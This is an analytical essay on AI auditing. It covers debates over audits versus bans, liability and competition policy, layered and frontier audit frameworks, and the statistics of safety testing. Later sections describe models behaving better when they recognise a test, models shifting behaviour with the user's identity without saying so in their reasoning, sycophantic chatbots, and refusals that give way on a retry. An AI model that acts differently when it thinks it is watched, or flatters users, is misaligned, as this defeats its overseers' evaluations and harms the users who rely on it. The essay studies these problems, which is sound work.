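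The AI Now Institute's staff do not oppose assessment itself. According to the institute's *Press Archives*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed Wired in November 2026 to the existing field of risk assessment and its rigorous standards. A month earlier, AI Now's Alli Finn said "We can't trust them to grade their own homework" about a proposed AI pledge for the COP31 climate summit. The pledge had no concrete climate targets and let the signatories decide what steps to take.

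The institute made much the same complaint about audits in 2023, but it now argues less about how to examine AI systems and more about who may build the infrastructure for them, who pays for it, and whether local governments can block it.

### Remedies that set limits or change incentives

A bright-line rule forbids something outright, so nobody has to weigh the risks case by case. One example is data minimization, which the AI Now Institute's *Our Research Areas* describes as rules that prohibit excessive or harmful data collection and use. Such a rule might forbid a chatbot company from using health conversations for advertising, even if the chatbot performed well in tests. A moratorium on data centers is another bright-line rule.

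Competition policy deals with power more directly. In 2023 Myers West called competition law central to regulating generative AI, because only a few firms have the data and computing power needed to build it. According to press coverage collected by the AI Now Institute, she and Amba Kak, both former Federal Trade Commission officials, argued that the agency could use its powers over competition and consumer harm without waiting for new legislation. Customers and smaller developers can refuse bad terms if they have more companies to choose from. But more competition would not make every product safer, since rival chatbot makers might compete by flattering their users more.

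Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has happened. Nobody has to predict the harm, which is an advantage over an audit when people can use a product for almost anything. But the injured person has to sue and prove the case, often against a company with far more money.

The AI Now Institute also contrasts broad audits with narrow inspections, in which a regulator checks whether a company has violated one clearly stated standard. The regulator usually considers other evidence too, including testimony from executives. AI Now's examples include the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago's algorithms and the investigations of Clearview AI.

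An auditor told to look for risks to fundamental rights might have measured the accuracy of Clearview's facial recognition software, compared error rates between groups, interviewed police officers and written a list of recommendations. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office only had to determine whether Clearview had broken data protection law. In May 2022 it fined the company more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in the UK.

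Even so, enforcement was slow. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal overturned the penalty in 2023 because it thought the regulator lacked jurisdiction. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025. A narrow inspection also requires an existing standard. A regulator who inspected GPT-4o in April 2025 would have had no specific rule to apply on how much a chatbot may flatter its users. An auditor with a more open assignment would have been more likely to notice the problem but would have had no power to punish it.

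### Whether auditing crowds out these remedies

Audits could displace stronger remedies. Legislators and campaigners have limited time, and they may spend it on an audit law. Companies can cite a favorable audit to argue against a proposed ban. An audit law could also shield companies from lawsuits or override stricter local rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

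Lobbyists do use existing rules to argue against new ones. In October 2026 the New York City Council considered ten AI proposals that included civil penalties, private rights to sue, rewards for whistleblowers and possible criminal penalties. In testimony by Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, the US Chamber of Commerce objected that these overlapping measures would create substantial litigation risk. It also suggested that the council consider whether the bills were necessary, since New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, an AI safety law.

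Crowding out might work this way, but the Chamber was pointing to a safety law, not an audit. It had also opposed prescriptive regulation four years earlier, so it would probably have resisted the city's bills anyway.

The events of 2026 also provide evidence against the claim that audits shut out stronger remedies altogether. Auditing grew that year, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals. If the claim were true, stronger remedies should have become rare.

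Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

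Outright limits had support too. In October, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's data center moratorium, according to the AI Now Institute, which co-hosted the event where he spoke. Legislators can also put bans and audits in the same law. The draft of the EU's AI Act prohibited some uses of AI as contrary to human rights and required audits of other high-risk systems before release, according to Data & Society.

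So stronger remedies are still possible alongside audits, though audits may delay or weaken them. The lawsuits are poor evidence on whether they do, because the nonprofits rely on California's existing laws against unfair business practices and did not have to compete for a legislature's attention. A lawsuit is also only an attempt at a remedy, and nobody knows how many bans would have passed if audits had been less popular. A better test would compare similar states with and without audit laws, or look for bills in which legislators replaced a ban with an audit, but AI Now's report does neither.

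The institute's recent statements suggest a different obstacle, a federal bill that would override local powers. It saw this bill as the danger to local moratoria in November 2026. Companies can lobby for such a bill whether or not anyone audits them.

AI Now also treats the industry's comfort with audits as a reason for suspicion. Jumaane Williams, New York City's public advocate, applied similar reasoning at a council hearing in October 2026. According to the New York City Public Advocate's *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026), he asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google which guardrail they would resist hardest, implying that lawmakers should aim for that one. But a company's attitude is an unreliable guide to what a rule would achieve. A company may welcome audits because they are weak, or because they find faults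 that would otherwise drive customers away. It may also resist a rule because the rule is badly written.

### The evidence that bans and lawsuits need

Defenders of audits can reply that the alternatives need evidence, which auditors can supply. Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits do not guarantee accountability, but they produce information that others can use for purposes such as checking compliance with regulations or helping to establish who was responsible for a harm. A ban on using health conversations for advertising, for example, would do little if nobody could check whether companies obeyed it.

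Evidence matters just as much in court. Data & Society points out that trade secrets and people's tendency to trust automated decisions make it difficult for victims to prove that an AI system harmed them. It wants developers to publish documentation of their tests so that people can challenge whether the testing was thorough. The AI Now Institute itself notes that the impact assessments companies do under the EU's data protection law leave a paper trail that regulators can use to monitor compliance with specific rules.

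The states' case against OpenAI seems well suited to this kind of evidence. The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT behaved differently from how the company presented it, and comparing a system with claims about it is an auditor's basic task. An audit from before the company made its claims could show what the company knew when it made them.

The reply is a good answer to the idea that governments must choose between audits and stronger remedies, but it gives audits only a supporting role. The reply also depends on who sees the audit results. A report that stays with the developer is of little use to a victim who does not know it exists, and a favorable report may help the company defend itself.

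Some remedies need little help from AI auditors. A city can decide on a data center moratorium using electricity and water records, and the nonprofits' lawsuit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The reply also doesn't answer Gansky and McDonald's question, because evidence of how well the phone company's chatbot works cannot settle whether the company should have replaced its staff with it.

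## The case for keeping audits central despite their limits

Defenders of auditing usually concede that no audit could settle whether the phone company should have replaced its staff. But they argue that auditors can find a great deal of harm if some examine the developer, others the model and others the finished product, and if they share their results. On this view, called the layered defense, coordinated audits will miss some harm but find enough to justify a central role in policy.

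### Three layers

The fullest version is the three-layered approach that Mökander and colleagues proposed for language models in 2023 and extended to generative AI in general in their 2024 chapter. It combines audits of how companies manage software projects, computer scientists' methods for testing models, and the safety checks that consumer goods go through before sale.

In a governance audit, the auditor examines the company that trains the model. She reviews its procedures for developing models and managing risks, and works out who is responsible for what, so that someone is accountable for failures. She also makes sure there is a dated record of the model's intended purpose, training data, design choices and tests. This requires the most access of the three kinds of audit, including access to documents, staff, facilities and training data, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The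 full report goes to the company's managers and directors and normally stays private, though regulators and companies that build on the model may receive parts of it.

A model audit takes place after initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. In their 2023 paper, Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least four properties: performance on a wide range of tasks, robustness to unexpected or hostile prompts, information security (how hard it is to extract private training data), and truthfulness. They chose properties that relate to a known risk, carry over predictably to products, and can be measured with existing tools. Unjust discrimination does not qualify, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and local law. The auditor needs roughly the same access as the model's own engineers, including its parameters and training data, but does not need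 to see how the company makes decisions.

An application audit examines a product that uses the model. In the functionality part, the auditor asks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it fits the uses that the model's developer allows. In the impact part, she sets the purpose aside and looks only at the product's effects on users, social groups and the environment. She assesses these effects before release, perhaps in a sandbox that imitates real use, and monitoring continues afterward. She often needs only ordinary query access, sometimes with data on what users typed, and may also interview users.

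The three audits are supposed to inform one another. The governance auditor makes sure the developer states which uses it allows, and the model auditor documents the model's weaknesses. The application auditor then checks whether the product stays within the allowed uses and takes those weaknesses into account. Records of how products behave in use go back to the developer, who should use them to revise the model and its documentation. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a procedure for doing so. Different organizations can carry out the three audits, since few have the skills for all of them. For a medical device, the application audit could become part of the existing approval process.

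### A mental-health chatbot in all three

Suppose, for example, that a startup offers a support chatbot for people with anxiety or depression. It rents a general model from a large developer and adds its own instructions, a warm personality and a memory of earlier conversations.

The governance auditor visits the large developer and finds that its rules allow emotional support but forbid diagnosis and treatment. She also finds that it updates the model every few weeks without warning the companies that use it, and that no employee is responsible for reports of self-harm from those companies. Nobody could have discovered this last gap by querying the chatbot, but the auditor still doesn't know what the chatbot would tell a person in crisis.

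The model auditor tests the model before the startup has changed anything. The model answers questions about antidepressants well in standard English, but makes more mistakes when the messages contain slang or spelling errors. The auditor also tries to extract personal details from any counseling transcripts in the training data, and succeeds twice. He could test truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but Mökander and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialized field. He also can't judge whether the chatbot's warmth is good for a lonely user, because the startup has not yet written the instructions that produce it.

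The application auditor starts by reading both reports. She sees that the startup advertises an "AI therapist," which goes beyond what the developer allows. Because of the model auditor's findings, she includes misspelled messages in her tests. She also hires clinicians to play patients, and the chatbot congratulates a patient with an eating disorder on skipping lunch. After launch, usage records show that some people talk to the chatbot for hours every night, and in interviews a few say they have stopped seeing friends. The startup changes the chatbot's instructions and sends the records to the developer. The next governance audit will show whether the developer has read them.

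Each auditor found something the other two would probably have missed, and the application auditor did better work because she had the earlier reports. This is a good argument for coordinating audits.

The audits would still miss some harms. A user who stops writing may have recovered or become much worse, and the records look the same either way. Another user may be grateful for a chatbot that keeps her from seeking treatment she needs, and so not complain. Many people will take the same troubles to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single purpose for a functionality audit to examine. And if a health insurer closes its counseling service because the chatbot is cheaper, none of the three auditors is responsible for asking whether it should.

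### How much the layers add up to

Three layers of audits can catch more faults than one, but only faults of a kind that auditors look for. Suppose a chatbot has 100 faults, and the auditors at each layer find half of those that the others have missed. Then only 12 or 13 remain (100 × 0.5³ = 12.5). But if 40 of the 100 are of a kind that no auditor looks for, such as a dependence that grows over several months, about 47 or 48 remain (40 + 60 × 0.5³ = 47.5). A fourth layer with the same blind spot would remove fewer than four of them.

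The image of nets also describes the proposal poorly. Mökander and colleagues wanted some overlap between audits but warned that too much wastes resources and blurs responsibility. Many harms are therefore left mainly to one layer. For example, they assign discrimination, and the harms of relying too heavily on a humanlike system, mainly to application audits. Yet they would require only governance and model audits of all developers, and would use application audits more selectively.

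The layered defense has a weakness because the harms that depend most on the individual user, which Cha and other critics of testing emphasize, are left to application audits, the layer a product is most likely to lack. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring these audits for sensitive uses such as mental health. That would be harder for general chatbots, where sensitive conversations are mixed with requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets.

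The approach is also an untested design. Mökander and colleagues based it on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers. They report no trial in which auditors carried out all three audits on one system and counted what they found. Coordinated audits plausibly find more than separate ones, but this work does not show how much more.

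### The limits its proponents accept

One of the three main limits that Mökander and colleagues name is that the metrics are weak, especially in construct validity for truthfulness and robustness. Companies may also tune their models to whatever metric the auditors adopt. The researchers answer that courts settle disputes about truth every day without an agreed philosophical definition of it, and that auditors can likewise use imperfect measures and improve them. This answer is reasonable when a rough measure is better than none, but it does not help if the measure rewards the wrong behavior, as user ratings did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

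Another limit is the lack of institutions to carry out the audits. The 2023 paper lists five candidates: private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, nonprofits and international organizations. It does not choose among them, although it says an audit is only as good as the institution behind it. Three years later, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) said that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors the companies select.

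The remaining limit is that some risks do not come from a fault in the technology. Mökander and colleagues give the example of a very capable language model that could take work away from translators and copywriters, which is not necessarily a failure of the model. They think deliberately building less capable models would be counterproductive because society would lose the benefits. How quickly the change comes and who receives the gains matter more, and they leave both to social and political reform.

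In the 2024 chapter, Mökander and colleagues add that any fixed procedure will become obsolete as systems grow more autonomous and adaptable, though they drop this point from the list in their conclusion.

Defenders of audits reply that the inability of audits to address every risk "does not diminish their merits." They are right that a limited tool can be useful, as a smoke alarm is worth having even if it cannot detect carbon monoxide. But they assume that an audit has no effect on the harms it misses. A family that believes its smoke alarm also detects carbon monoxide may never buy a carbon monoxide alarm, and would then be less safe from the gas than if it had known the smoke alarm's limits. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns of a similar danger, that a poorly designed system of outside AI assessment could overlook the most consequential sources of risk and neglect the harms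 that affect people most.

In the example of automation, Mökander and colleagues also concede a good deal to the structural objection. Supporters of the AI Now Institute could accept nearly all of it, but Mökander and colleagues think political reform can accompany audits, while AI Now fears that audits will replace reform.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, calls for auditors to have more access and is more specific about how far to trust their results. It covers developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones, and mainly developers that keep their models' weights private. The large developer might therefore be covered, but the startup with the support chatbot would not. Brundage and colleagues expect other assessments to deal with particular products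 and industries, so their proposal would strengthen the upper layers of the three-layered approach but not the application layer.

They want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud, weapons development and sexual images of people who did not consent;
- unintended behavior, such as a system that permanently deletes important files;
- information security, including theft of a model's weights or of customers' data;
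- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI, psychosis that AI induces or encourages, and help with self-harm.

The last category matters for the dispute with the skeptics because it includes harms that develop between a chatbot and its user. In a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, omit this category, and company policies and the EU's code of practice cover it only in part. An auditor who checked only for compliance with the two state laws could ignore the users who had stopped seeing their friends.

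The researchers tested their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The four categories covered every case that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is some evidence that the list is broad enough, but the test is biased in its favor because people report incidents when something identifiable has gone wrong, and a gradual loss of skill or a slow decline in a profession rarely looks like an incident.

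Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out such structural risks, including the loss of analytical skills as people hand their thinking to AI, economic transformation, and society's greater vulnerability to power cuts as it relies on AI. They do not object to audits of these risks, but their framework is not designed for them. Even a perfect audit under this proposal would therefore not address most of AI Now's concerns.

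Within the four categories, they want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Otherwise auditors may commit an "abstraction error," in which they reach a correct conclusion about one part and wrongly apply it to the whole. For instance, an auditor may correctly find that the public chatbot is well protected, but employees may use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may carry them out in pieces when connected to other software. Or the company may guard its public service carefully but its model weights badly, so that a thief who steals the weights can run the model without the protections the auditor tested.

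### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can check everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state an AI Assurance Level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how much confidence the conclusions deserve.

| Level | Typical audit | What auditors can establish | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
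| 2, moderate | Several months or more; a partial view of the model's internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; whether staff follow the rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any part of the company | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
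| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The researchers estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Those are small sums for a leading developer, but the startup could hardly afford even a level 1 audit.

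In January 2026 only level 1 was achievable, and few audits had reached it. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first that did. They expected level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

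A company that set out to deceive its auditors might well succeed at either of the levels Brundage and colleagues recommend. At level 1, the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. A typical favorable conclusion would be that in three weeks of queries they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion makes its limits clear, but the company could easily shorten it to "independently audited" in a press release. Brundage and colleagues point out that financial auditing has long had a similar "expectations gap": the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. A standard grade on every report should make such exaggeration harder.

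The grades rise mainly with access, time and resistance to deception, not with the range of harms an audit covers. Suppose a developer promises to run a certain test for emotional dependence. At level 4, auditors could be almost certain that it ran the test on the right model and reported the true score, but if the test measures dependence poorly, users are no safer. Brundage and colleagues do tell auditors to check that tests measure what they are supposed to and reflect real conditions of use, but that requires better research on harm, and greater access to the company supplies only part of that research.

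### Keeping an audit up to date

Brundage and colleagues also answer the complaint that audits go out of date. They want auditors to examine each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Governance and safety culture might need a thorough review once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor anything that can change overnight, such as how the company's public AI service behaves.

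Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, including the model's version, its safety settings and how the company offers it to users. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the model again. In the support chatbot example, the developer could no longer update the model every few weeks and keep the same certificate without further review.

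This is better than leaving a dated report on a website for years. However, Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on what counts as a material change, and that a system's behavior may change subtly or gradually. For example, a reviewer who considered the changes in the April 2025 GPT-4o update one at a time might have approved them all. The way people use a model can also change while the model stays the same, such as when thousands of people begin to treat a homework helper as a confidant.

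Monitoring software also works only if its designers know what to look for. As Krywko reports, frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A certificate that expires on time keeps people from relying on an old result, but it does not give auditors a good test for the new system.

### From useful to central

An instrument is central to a policy if other important decisions depend on its result, such as whether a product may go on sale, whether a company can buy insurance, or whether a court considers the company careful. Few defenders of audits ask for this much. In the 2024 chapter, Mökander and colleagues explain how to audit generative AI well if policymakers want it, and write that arguing for such audits is not their main aim. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing complements regulation rather than replacing it, and that many of their recommendations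 depend on, or benefit from, whistleblower protection, disclosure rules and clear liability. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to accounting firms and calls them a critical part of the safeguards, which is a weaker claim than calling them central.

Audits can be useful, even central, without being reliable enough to be the only check. Suppose 20 of 100 mental-health chatbots have a serious fault, and auditors find it in 12 of them without failing any sound ones. The other 8 pass along with the 80 sound chatbots, so the faulty share falls from 20% of all the chatbots to about 9% of those that pass (8 of 88). That is a large improvement for one instrument, but if a regulator let every chatbot that passed go on sale without further checks, about one in eleven of those approved would be faulty.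 Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the fault is and what else would catch it.

Defenders can argue that the limits of auditing will shrink, and some limits probably will. Governments can create bodies to accredit auditors and inspect their work, researchers can improve the metrics, and automation can lower the cost. But Brundage and colleagues add that auditors may need more computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel the savings. Better audits also will not settle how to share the gains from automation, which Mökander and colleagues consider a political question. The prospect of better audits is a good reason to fund their development, but it only weakly supports depending on them now, and does not support it at all if the limits turn out to be permanent.

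A stronger argument is that other remedies cannot work without audits. Some insurers are moving to exclude harms from AI, partly because they have too little information to set a price. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give them comparable data on different companies, and government departments could require an audit before they buy an AI system. Neither use needs a perfect audit, so this argument holds even if the limits of audits are permanent. If audited companies lead to fewer claims than the rest, an insurer can charge them less, even if the auditors miss half of the faults. However, Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mostly with the everyday risks of using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

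International agreements demand more of audits. Rival governments are unlikely to let each other inspect their best AI systems, so an agreement between the United States and China on safety standards might need independent auditors whom both trust. It might also need level 4 audits, because each side would suspect the other of cheating. If that level proves unattainable, audits cannot verify compliance with such an agreement.

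Even a remedy that depends on audits need not put them at the center. Laws against drunk driving depend on breath tests, but a legislature has to set the alcohol limit, the police have to stop the cars, and a court has to impose the penalty. Brundage and colleagues observe that current AI regulation contains few substantive standards and generally requires companies only to have some safety policy. Under such rules, an auditor is like a police officer who has a breath test but no legal limit to compare the reading with. She can report that the company followed its own policy, but that policy may be weak.

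Perhaps the best argument for audits is that nobody has a better source of evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that without audits, outsiders have to take companies at their word or rely on poor signals, such as tests by people with very little information or how trustworthy a company's leaders seem. Companies cannot publish everything, because some details would help criminals or competitors. Governments could do the inspections, but most find it hard to recruit and keep enough experts. Public institutes in Britain and the United States have nevertheless tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Their results support giving outside examiners privileged access, whether they are private auditors or public inspectors.

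This argument would also hold even if the limits of audits were permanent, because audits need only be better than the alternatives. How much better they are depends on the question. Audits have a strong claim to a central place in checking whether a developer protects its model weights, follows its own release procedure or offers the public the same model that it tested, because outsiders can learn very little about these matters by other means. Even so, whistleblowers and court orders can sometimes reveal more than a cooperative audit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned from OpenAI employees about a warning that the company's account had not described.

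When the harm occurs in people's lives, others may recognize it before any auditor does, such as a psychiatrist who sees five patients with similar delusions about the same chatbot, a lawyer with several similar cases, or parents and teachers. An application auditor could collect their reports and check them against the startup's records, which would make her work much more valuable. But her audit and a good complaints system would then depend equally on each other. Counting the people who lost their counselors when the insurer closed its service doesn't require an AI auditor.

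## Can testing show that a model will not cause harm?

Auditors can use a single transcript to prove that a chatbot can give dangerous advice, but they cannot prove that it never will, because the next response may differ from all the harmless ones they have seen. Dangerous abilities raise the same problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. A clean result is still some evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how much.

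### What a clean result proves

Let p be the chance that a conversation goes wrong, and assume for now that each test is an independent random sample of the conversations people will have. The chance that one test shows no failure is 1 − p, and the chance that n tests show none is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who has seen n clean tests can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value she cannot rule out is the solution of

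(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be if it did not appear in a trial.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people then have a billion conversations with the chatbot, as many as 300,000 could go wrong, though the true number may be far lower, or even zero. To show that no more than about 1,000 would go wrong, the auditor would need three million clean tests. To lower the limit to one failure, she would need three billion, three times the number of conversations.

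Whether a ceiling of 0.03% is low enough depends on the harm. A company could probably accept 300,000 clumsy jokes, but not 300,000 replies that encourage suicide.

Public test sets are much smaller than 10,000 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. A perfect result on the widely used AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest set in the review has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to 0.14%. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59.4% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

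Evaluators often send each prompt only once, which adds another source of error. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single replies from a small Llama model with the majority result of 20 replies to the same prompt. The two matched 92.5% of the time, so testing each prompt once would have misjudged about one prompt in 13.

The count also depends on what the auditor calls a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its replies. Gemma produced almost none, but 14.14% of its replies were classified as failures to refuse. The definition changed how the two models compared, and it would also change any forecast of failures among a billion users.

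### Why real audits do worse than the formula

The rule of three describes an ideal audit. Real tests are rarely independent. An auditor might write 100 scenarios and have a program reword each of them 100 times, which gives her 10,000 prompts. If all the versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, she has in effect run only 100 tests, and the ceiling is about 3% instead of 0.03%. Graders also make mistakes. If the program that reads the replies misses half of the failures, the ceiling doubles, and the 300,000 possible failures become 600,000.

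Those errors can be estimated and corrected, but it is harder to correct for test prompts that differ from what people actually type. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem when it studied whether chatbots admit to being AI. Earlier researchers had relied almost entirely on questions that they or a machine had written, such as "Are you a robot?" AISI asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would try to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and collected 3,152 questions in five languages. Only 31% of people asked directly. The wording of the question and the context of the conversation affected the answer more than the choice of model did. These questions came from hypothetical scenarios, so real ones may vary even more.

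Conversations can also run much longer than tests. If one conversation in 100 went on for more than 50 messages, and one in 100 of those went wrong because of its length, a billion conversations would include 100,000 such failures. An auditor who sent only single prompts would find none of them, even if she sent ten million. Sharma and colleagues found Claude writing romantic messages for its users in conversations of this length.

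Finally, the version people use may differ from the one the auditor tested, especially if she had access only early in development. Even if the model is the same, the product includes other components.

### One model, two ways in

Most evaluators test a model through its API, which lets software send prompts and receive replies, but most of the public uses an app or website, where the company adds standing instructions, moderation and other features. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested whether results from the API hold for the website.

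The researchers took 198 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. They put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant through OpenAI's API and through the ChatGPT website without logging in, with web search on and off, and ran each combination three times. They collected all 4,812 replies within a week. They counted a question as inconsistent if the three runs did not all produce the same answer.

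| | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ: correct answers | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| BBQ: inconsistent questions | 13.1% | 14.7% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench: correct answers | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| SafetyBench: inconsistent questions | 6.4% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

An auditor who ran SafetyBench in the usual way, through the API and without search, would have reported an error rate of 11.5%. On the website with search, the rate was 15.6%, about a third higher. A fixed adjustment could not have corrected for this, because the website had a higher error rate than the API when search was off and a lower one when it was on. On BBQ, the gaps between the API and the website were small enough to be due to chance.

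Some of the differences did not affect the scores. With search on, only 4% of the web pages that either the API or the website cited for a question were cited by both. There were also six refusals, spread over four BBQ questions. Three of these questions produced a refusal in only one of three runs under the same conditions. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if people can get past it by asking again. Six refusals are weak evidence that this happens often, but a test that ran each question only once could not have detected it.

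The study covers one model in one week, and some of the questions may have been in its training data. A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is also not the same as harm to a user. But the results do show that a model's score when used one way is an unreliable guide to its score when used another way. The obvious remedy is to test the product itself, but that takes more work. Encarnación and colleagues had to automate browser sessions and space out their questions to collect replies from the website, and they want developers or governments to provide stable facilities for such tests.

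### Who the user appears to be

Transluce's experiment with different users, which Krywko described, raises the more awkward possibility that the auditor's identity affects the result. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published it in August 2026. They used 280 real and invented identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. In the main experiment, they ran Claude models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and supplied the user's name, email address and background. The tasks were not directly related to the user.

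On average, when the user was a well-known person in AI, compared with a member of the public:

- Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said in an ethical dilemma fell by 1.4 percentage points;
- its estimate of its chances of solving a hard problem fell by 1.5 points;
- its grades for other replies fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale;
- it refused borderline requests about as often as before.

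For some individuals the effects were much larger. For Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the confidence figure fell by 5.0 points, and replies to borderline requests were 7.3 points less likely to show suspicion. For the linguist Emily Bender, such replies were 14 points more likely to show suspicion. Zhong and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment, and they think the behavior is almost certainly an accident of training.

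The effect extends beyond Claude. In a comparison of 24 models from six families, Askell's name lowered the confidence figure in 22, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Made-up employees of AI organizations produced smaller shifts in the same direction as the famous names. An unknown auditor with a recognizable employer could therefore have some effect on what she measures.

Effects of one or two points would rarely change an audit's conclusion. It is also unclear which way they would shift the results, since Claude described itself more cautiously to AI experts but gave some of them more help with doubtful requests. Most of the tasks measured what models reported about themselves or how they graded text, and Zhong and colleagues did not test whether performance in important work changes too. The result matters more as a warning about the many tests that use invented names and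 companies, because they will miss any behavior that depends on real identities.

Auditors may not be able to spot the effect by reading a model's reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. The user's identity came up in 64% of reasoning traces from GLM-4.6, an older model, and in 30% of those from Claude Opus 4.5. The figure was below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, although their behavior still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 63%, was an exception among recent models.

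### When a test looks like a test

A model may also behave better when a situation resembles a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes this as a growing problem, since an auditor who sees only the better behavior will overestimate how safe the model is. This is also a serious objection to the rule of three, because clean tests put no upper limit on the failure rate in use if the model behaves differently there.

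Researchers have responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic's changes to Petri, its automated auditing tool, led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed signs of recognizing a test. In another project, Anthropic gave the automated auditor real system instructions, tools and code. Its audits were then judged more realistic in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%.

In both projects, rates of misbehavior stayed broadly the same for most models or measures. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the less realistic tests had not missed much. But later results conflict. Anthropic's reports on newer Claude models describe more misbehavior when the models are less aware of being tested, while studies of some other models found less. Researchers working on Petri also judged their progress by what models put into words, and Zhong and colleagues found that behavior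 can depend on something a model no longer mentions.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors cannot trust test environments alone and need samples of how a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use do not let anyone anticipate problems.

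### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Defenders of testing have a good answer to at least the part of the objection about numbers. An auditor can learn more from each test than whether the model failed.

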